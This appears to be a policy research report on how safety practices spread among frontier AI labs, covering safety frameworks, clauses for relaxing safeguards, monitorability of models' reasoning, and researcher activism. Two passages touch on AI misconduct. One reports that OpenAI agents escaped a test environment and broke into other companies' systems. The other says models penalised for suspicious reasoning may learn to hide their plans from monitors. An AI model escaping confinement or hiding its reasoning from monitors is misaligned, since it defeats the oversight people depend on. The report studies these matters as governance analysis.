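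These cases are also a biased sample. Historians and journalists write about norms that changed a field or failed spectacularly, and rarely about proposals that everyone ignored. He Jiankui's breach is famous because he announced it, and a scientist who kept such an experiment quiet might be missing from any comparison. The cases are not fully independent either. The organisers of the H5N1 pause partly copied the recombinant DNA moratorium, and Baltimore helped lead both Asilomar and the 2015 summit. Repeated use of an approach is weaker evidence that it works when the same people keep choosing it.

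Applying these lessons to AI companies requires further caution. By November 1941, Smyth reports, the US government had approved about $300,000 for 16 uranium projects (roughly $7 million today). A frontier model can cost billions to train, so a company that delays one has far more to lose than a university laboratory that postponed an experiment. And journals, which enforced fission secrecy in 1940, have no power over a company's products.

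The scale of frontier AI could make some breaches easier to notice. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic. A frontier lab needs large data centres and many staff, some of whom would know if it had skipped an important safety test. But those staff have confidentiality duties, and an outsider who can see a data centre can't tell which tests the company ran there.

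## Which safety practices have spread between AI labs, and how?

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a safety practice spreading from one AI lab to others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and within about two years eleven other companies had one. But the companies copied the idea of a framework more readily than one another's strictest commitments, and clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards seem to have spread in much the same way as the frameworks themselves.

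### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would protect it better against misuse and theft. If the protections weren't ready in time, the company would pause. Anthropic hoped that rivals would publish similar policies. Anthropic (2026) later judged that this had worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so "within a few months".

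The dates are only loosely consistent with other labs imitating Anthropic. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates OpenAI's framework to 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's. Governments were also pressing the labs for safety policies. In October 2023, OpenAI described its work on the framework in a statement for an AI safety summit in Britain. According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, that statement reported progress on voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July, two months before Anthropic published its policy.

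Anthropic and OpenAI may also have taken the idea from the same source, even if it looks as if one copied the other. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, an independent evaluator, with first proposing responsible scaling policies.

Job moves explain little of how safety frameworks spread between labs. The frameworks spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and DeepMind, whereas in 2025 engineers were far more likely to leave those two labs for Anthropic than to move the other way. The hiring data come from after the first frameworks, and former colleagues could still have discussed the idea, but there is no sign that either lab got its framework by hiring someone from Anthropic.

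The best evidence of imitation is in two footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy. In one, OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those Anthropic had introduced in its updated policy six months earlier. In the other, OpenAI credits Meta's framework, then about two months old, with helping to inspire its own criteria for which risks to track. OpenAI could have learned this by reading its rivals' websites. If so, the borrowing depended on labs publishing their policies and didn't require anyone at OpenAI to know anyone at Anthropic or Meta.

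Most of the later adopters published safety frameworks after promising governments they would. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did so in the last few weeks before the Paris summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had kept the pledge and named six that hadn't. The six faced no penalty beyond bad publicity, so although governments had organised the pledge, it worked more like a norm than a law.

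One of the twelve, the Abu Dhabi company G42, had help from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. So an outside organisation can bring a practice to a company with few ties to the frontier labs.

| Step | Date | Likeliest explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | METR's proposal, taken up by founders who had left OpenAI partly over safety | Governments were already asking for commitments |
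| OpenAI | December 2023 | Imitation and government pressure together | OpenAI may have started before it saw Anthropic's policy |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Imitation, with the Seoul summit days away | Eight months is a long delay for simple copying |
| Nine more companies | Mostly by February 2025 | The pledge to governments | Six other companies ignored it |
| Legal requirements | From 2025 | Legislators building on what labs already did | Some might have regulated anyway |

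### When the law takes over

A norm that most large companies already follow is easier to write into law, because few of them can call it impractical. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

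These laws have already changed what OpenAI covers. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category it would only research. A second framework, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, covers both harmful manipulation and nuclear and radiological risks (OpenAI, 2026). Its threshold for harm is also much lower. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the older framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

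The change on manipulation may have affected written policy more than practice. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

The Californian law could also discourage ambitious promises. It lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. That fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a public finding that a lab broke its own commitments could do the lab more harm. The safest response for a company's lawyers is to make its promises weaker or vaguer.

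Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two safety documents, one for regulators and a voluntary one that goes further in places. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025 and rewrote its voluntary policy two months later, dropping its best-known commitment. The law requires large labs to have a framework, but it doesn't stop them from dropping voluntary commitments.

### A framework on paper

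A company can have a framework without committing to much. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. The table's last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion.

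| Area | Median score | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap between the first and last columns roughly measures how poorly good provisions spread. The median is a third of the combined score, but it would be close to it if companies readily copied one another's best ideas. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily have borrowed methods from banks or airlines, so a lack of known methods can't be the main obstacle.

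Some companies have good provisions that few others have adopted. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. OpenAI had the strongest advisory group for safety decisions, and G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for risk. By contrast, ten of the twelve companies explained at least moderately well how they decide whether to develop or release a model. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

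These results don't suggest that close ties between the frontier labs have made their governance similar. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, but xAI, Meta and DeepMind scored between 12% and 16%. The five averaged about 25%, not far above the 20% average of the other seven companies. The frontier labs compete for the same researchers, but researchers who change labs don't seem to spread the rules for who can stop a launch.

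The scores warrant caution because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the researchers had to judge how well each passage met a criterion. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which might have raised G42's score even without favouritism, because the people writing it knew what SaferAI looks for.

A more basic limit is that the study scored documents rather than conduct. A lab may test more or less carefully than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. There is some evidence that practices spread too. In May 2025, Anthropic activated protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. OpenAI introduced stricter biological safeguards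 that July, but both labs' models were approaching dangerous abilities at about the same time, so OpenAI might have done this without Anthropic's example.

### Permission to relax

A lab that keeps strict safeguards while its rivals drop theirs may lose customers without making the world much safer. Several companies have therefore written clauses that let them relax their safeguards if others do.

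Clauses that let a lab take its competitors' risks into account seem to have appeared in the same order as the labs' safety frameworks. Anthropic's original policy contained a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Later that year, DeepMind added a version that let it cite a small increase in risk relative to competitors when justifying a release. This order is weak evidence of copying, because three companies would match it by chance one time in six, and Meta's threshold, which applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, came before OpenAI's clause. The companies also faced the same competition, so each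 could have arrived at the idea independently.

Before using its clause, OpenAI must confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. If every lab had this clause, labs could weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful lab's, but no further.

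A rule that allows small increases in risk does not cap the total. Suppose each lab may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk that existing models already pose. If ten releases in a row each added the full 5%, they would together raise the risk by 63%, though each lab could truthfully call its own contribution small.

### Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

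Another reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available. Williams and Freund add that a threshold that triggers a very costly response gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it.

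The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could loosen if others failed to match them. The new one starts lower, and Anthropic will do more if others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, names three situations:

1. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a model that could automate the work of large research teams, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
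2. If all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts, and delay if necessary.
3. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to implement, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The third commitment is close to a written rule for spreading norms, since it requires Anthropic to imitate. The second is much harder to trigger. If five such competitors each had an independent 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time. Anthropic would also have to know that all five qualified, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

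Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later saw it more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't keep, and they valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Their main worry about other labs was that those labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

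That may still happen, but Anthropic's rewrite can't explain all the weakening at other labs, because OpenAI and DeepMind had loosened their frameworks the year before. DeepMind's new version also removed some numerical thresholds and the names of the councils that review safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues criticise such changes mainly because they came without a published explanation, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab was applying what it had learned or backing away from its commitments.

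Anthropic changed its policy four more times between April and July 2026, and not every revision has loosened it. One change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, the power to approve reviewers of the company's risk reports. Another narrowed access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the remaining staff. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice that something is wrong.

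### Are the labs becoming less open?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so the other twelve companies averaged about 36.

The fall in scores probably overstates how far companies retreated from transparency. The researchers designed new indicators for 2025, and a company can score lower on a harder test without having become more secretive. The companies also prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven of the 13 did in 2025. The researchers wrote the other six from what they could find, and a company that declines to answer will usually score lower than one that helps.

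Declining to answer is a sign that the norm is weak, though. If companies expected customers or recruits to punish them for declining, more would have answered.

### When a deviation becomes normal

So far this loosening has mostly been deliberate. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how standards can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from research on the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. By the night before the launch, people who wanted to stop it had to prove that flying was dangerous, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove it was safe.

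Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift in the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false reassurance, and the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Overseers also grow too close to the organisation they oversee, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator. The researchers argue that all four causes are present at the frontier labs, which mostly write and enforce their own safety policies.

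The argument about past success is especially strong for AI. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 82% chance of getting through 20 releases without one, so such a record is weak evidence of safety. In a field with a few labs that watch one another closely, an uneventful release at one lab can reassure all of them, and false confidence may therefore spread faster than it did at NASA.

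But all three cases were disasters, and many organisations under commercial pressure never have one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. The theory also concerns deviations that go unnoticed, so it fits DeepMind's unexplained edits better than Anthropic's decision to drop its pause, which Anthropic announced and explained at length.

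The labs have also responded to at least one warning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause suggests that deviance had not become fully normal at OpenAI, since the company would otherwise presumably have fixed the vulnerability and kept training. A better test will be whether it responds the same way to a second, smaller incident.

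### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference tried to make it a norm for AI researchers to consider the effects of their work on society by requiring a statement in each paper about the possible benefits and harms. The conference has influence over researchers because publishing there helps them get jobs. It could easily check whether a paper included a statement, but not whether the author had thought seriously about the harms or would do anything about them. Authors could also declare that the requirement didn't apply to their work. The next year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with questions in a checklist.

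Authors thus learned to write about harms, which is easier to enforce than avoiding them. AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, shows a similar split. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers and one person classifying them, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, the field seems to have a well-established norm of admitting limitations, but not of having someone else check the results.

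### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that people or other AI systems could read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, but that developers might accidentally lose this ability. If a lab penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, for instance, the model may learn to hide its plans rather than abandon them. They urged developers to measure how well they can monitor the reasoning, publish the results, and take them into account when training and releasing models.

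OpenAI took the most visible action when it published a set of 13 evaluations in December 2025 for measuring how easily a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It is hard to credit the joint paper with this, because OpenAI had already warned in March 2025 against putting strong pressure on models' written reasoning during training. Anthropic and DeepMind had also studied the subject before the joint paper. The researchers who signed it were largely asking their employers to continue something that parts of those companies already favoured.

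Still, the paper showed researchers at each lab that colleagues elsewhere shared their view, which private support cannot do. The norm has also faced little competitive pressure so far, because readable reasoning is a by-product of how most labs build their models. A lab that found a cheaper or more capable design with unreadable reasoning would face a much harder choice about whether to follow the norm.

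### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each lab relaxed some of its usual safeguards to make the tests more revealing. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

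The exchange took place between direct competitors. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. So rivalry doesn't rule out this kind of cooperation. But both labs tested models already on the market, so the results couldn't delay a launch, and neither had to repeat the exercise or let the other publish whatever it liked.

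Having rivals test each other's models before release would do more for safety, but a company would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to its closest competitor. An outside evaluator can avoid that problem. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If other labs did the same, the evaluators could carry testing methods between companies whose staff can't discuss unreleased models.

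### The offer of shared limits

Until 2026, the labs' frameworks were mainly about how to protect a dangerous model. Last summer the discussion moved to how fast to build one. In June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and in July Altman said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition on the subject.

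In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs share a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Labs would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached a matching milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

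Pachocki also published how OpenAI's figures had changed since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He linked to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need to pace frontier development. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the information and said it was more than Anthropic did.

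Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. They proposed that labs agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they defended competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, but argued that other things mattered too.

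Anthropic responded "in kind" four days later, publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's cofounder and chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures but doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit by itself. Perplexity measures a model only after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool, but wrote that a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit.

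OpenAI disclosed sensitive figures, an outsider compared Anthropic unfavourably with OpenAI, and within two weeks Anthropic had disclosed the same kind of figures. This is the quickest documented case of one frontier lab copying another's safety practice. A close-knit field probably made that easier, since each scientist could count on the other's company to read what they wrote. It also helped that the practice was simple to copy and that anyone could see whether Anthropic had copied it.

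A limit would be much harder to copy. The lab closest to it would have to stop first, while competitors further behind could keep improving their models until they caught up. Each lab would also need to trust the others' measurements, which depend on the text they test on. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have exchanged measurements and proposals but have not committed to a numerical limit.

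## Can scarce researchers make their employers adopt a norm?

Executives decide whether a lab accepts a limit or delays a model, but they depend on researchers who are hard to replace. Those researchers can threaten to leave, refuse certain work or criticise their employer in public. In 2026, staff pressure helped change one military contract and probably some of OpenAI's political positions. But there is still no clear public case of researchers forcing a frontier lab to run a safety test or hold back a model.

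### Persuading and bargaining

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) studied campaigns by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019 and gave two explanations for their influence. The first is that researchers can persuade as an expert community. They have most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, when they know the decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought they met these conditions fairly well, but expected their influence to shrink as positions hardened and AI became a political issue.

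Researchers also bargain as workers. Their power depends on how much a disagreement would hurt their employer compared with how much it would hurt them. Belfield thought AI researchers were helped by the fact that their employers couldn't operate with only a few staff, many sold to a public that could switch to competitors, and demand for skilled staff exceeded supply. The researchers' main weaknesses were a lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements. Researchers seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

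Suppose a safety test would delay a launch and cost a lab $200 million. Twenty researchers say they will leave if the lab skips the test, and each departure would cost it $15 million. If the lab believes all of them, it expects skipping the test to cost $300 million, so it runs the test. If it expects only half of them to leave, that figure falls to $150 million, so it skips the test.

A researcher who can join a rival next week gives up little by leaving, so a threat to quit over a skipped safety test is believable. But if the rival skips the same test, the move does nothing for the norm, and managers may suspect that the researcher had another reason for leaving.

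The researchers with the most bargaining power may not be the ones who worry most about safety. Losing the person who best understands how to train its next model may delay a lab's release by months, while losing someone who designs tests for dangerous capabilities may cause no delay and could even lead to an earlier release. Talent concentration therefore helps a safety norm mainly when the people who make models more capable are willing to take risks to support the norm.

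Belfield's largest doubt was whether researchers would stay scarce. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and universities were training more. For the best researchers, demand seems to have grown faster than supply, since some pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Automation is a newer threat to their leverage. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. If AI systems take over more of the research too, researchers could lose much of that leverage just as decisions about safety become more important.

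### From Project Maven to the Pentagon letters

The best-known success of AI staff is the campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement. Two months later, Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

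That pledge could have become a lasting norm. Without a lasting norm, staff have to organise against each new project. Two anonymous Google employees called this "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" when they opposed a censored search engine for China later that year. But Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025.

A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree without bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

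In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to allow these two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter eventually drew between 900 and 1,000 signatures. Military use is a different issue from pre-release testing, but staff had the same means of pressuring their employers.

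The signatories accused the government of exploiting each company's fear that its rivals would give in. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they thought this could work only while staff were unsure of their counterparts' views, and they hoped the letter would show how much agreement there was. The letter was a sensible response, since people who privately share a norm often underestimate how many others do. Staff at rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.

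Staff had shown that they agreed with each other, but their employers did not stay united. On 27 February, Altman told an all-hands meeting at OpenAI that a deal with the Pentagon was taking shape, and the company reached it within hours (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

Within days, Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI began adding a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that the new terms would also restrict the use of data bought from brokers, such as phone location records, and would exclude defence intelligence agencies unless the two sides changed the contract again. A legal expert called the surveillance terms a significant improvement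 but noted that they didn't address autonomous weapons, the letter's other concern.

Staff were not solely responsible for this. Customers were switching to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store charts for the first time, and Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before signing. Belfield's point about companies that sell to the public seems right here, because researchers gained leverage from customers' anger about the same thing.

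Google conceded less. In late April, it signed a contract for classified work the same day more than 600 employees sent its chief executive a protest letter. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own safety systems, according to The Decoder. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

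### Why did Google staff lose this time?

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) collected several explanations from current and former staff. Layoffs had made people more cautious. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Some staff did not know about the letter. A DeepMind researcher also thought automation was already weakening employees' position by reducing headcounts.

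Competition probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could not have kept such models out of classified military networks by refusing. Refusing had also become riskier, as the treatment of Anthropic showed.

Belfield described staff, managers and the government as three players who all had to agree before military work on AI could expand. That gave staff something close to a veto in 2018. By April 2026, staff at one company could at most keep that company out of military work, and the government could get what it wanted from a competitor. Researchers who want a lab to run a slow test face the same problem if customers can buy an untested model elsewhere.

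Google did leave one military project that year. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms (Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). The April letter can't have caused the withdrawal, which happened earlier. The withdrawal suggests that staff concerns may count for more when a company has a formal process for considering them before it signs anything.

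### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause".

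A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the incident caused alarm inside the labs, and it is the usual explanation for the statement's timing. The break-in may have brought in more signatures without being the source of the idea, since the statement doesn't mention it and Anthropic had already called in June for a coordinated way to pause.

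The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI helped shape its language. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever's, according to Willison (2026).

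All this support makes "Pacing the Frontier" a poor test of whether researchers can influence their employers. It asked the government to act, and two of the largest employers agreed, so staff who signed it were mostly not defying anyone. The February letter, by contrast, asked the companies to refuse a valuable customer.

The statement's careful wording also made it easier to sign. People could support preparing tools for a slowdown even if they disagreed about whether one would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "still softpedaling". A blunter statement might have given the public a more accurate idea of what some signatories believe, but many of the senior signatories would probably not have signed it.

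### What do the signature rates mean?

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of people on LinkedIn who listed each company as their employer. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the count. The last column below is a rough upper limit, which assumes that a quarter of each company's staff do research and that every signature came from one of them.

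| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Upper limit for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 13% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 8% |

OpenAI's rate of one signature for every thirty staff doesn't measure support among its researchers, because the staff count includes people in sales, recruitment and support, who may never have considered whether to sign. The signatures aren't all from researchers either. akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes an Anthropic recruiter and a security officer for Google Cloud's media customers. Google's signatures come from across the company, but its staff count seems far too low to cover all of it.

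LinkedIn headcounts are also unreliable. OpenAI's is more than double the 4,500 staff that press reports gave earlier in the year, and using the smaller figure would raise its signing rate from 3.3% to 7.8%. Anthropic's rate is the highest by any of these methods, perhaps because safety-minded people gathered there or because staff found it easier to sign a statement that their chief executive had signed.

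Not signing is hard to interpret too, since someone might disagree with the statement, dislike petitions or have been on holiday. Some supporters were evidently nervous. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list, 267 (nearly a quarter) signed anonymously, although most worked for companies that had endorsed the statement. Some may have feared online harassment more than trouble at work.

Even if every researcher signed, the signatures would be evidence only of endorsement. A researcher could sign and keep automating AI research as fast as before without breaking any promise. There would be evidence of a practice if a team stopped such work until it could monitor the results, and of a norm if colleagues objected when another team carried on.

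The statement may still have helped by making agreement visible across companies. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan both signed in July, and they were the two scientists whose companies exchanged figures on model capabilities in November and December. By then, each knew that the other supported preparing to slow down. But both are senior executives, so the exchange is weak evidence of what an ordinary researcher can achieve.

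### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence over OpenAI and other labs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI had also supported an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

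OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the company's policy positions ultimately followed from how quickly its technology was advancing. A third explanation, from people close to the companies, was that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI. If some regulation was coming anyway, it made sense to help write it.

Everyone in this dispute has a reason to prefer their own version of events. Researchers may want credit, and the company won't want to look as if its staff can overrule it. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but someone who dislikes the company's new positions might well exaggerate the researchers' role in them.

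The dropped donation is the strongest evidence of the researchers' influence, because they had criticised that group specifically. OpenAI's support for the two bills is weaker evidence, since political backlash would explain it about as well. A company may also back a bill at the last moment only because it expects the bill to pass.

The explanations overlap, though. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. An executive who believes this may change policy before anyone threatens to leave. The company could then truthfully say that nobody had forced the change, even though fear of losing staff had affected the decision.

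A better test would compare OpenAI with a company that faced the same backlash but whose researchers were less outspoken. If that company also began to support regulation, the pressure from OpenAI's staff probably made little difference. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems reasonable to credit researchers with some influence on OpenAI's lobbying. But a change in lobbying doesn't necessarily change safety practice, because a company can support an audit law and still test its own models poorly until the law takes effect.

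### How much dissent will a lab tolerate?

The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

All three employees had written publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they were fired, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Korbak was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so.

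Many of the three researchers' colleagues had expressed similar fears and kept their jobs, though the timing could suggest that OpenAI was punishing the three for their opinions. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules, and told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair.

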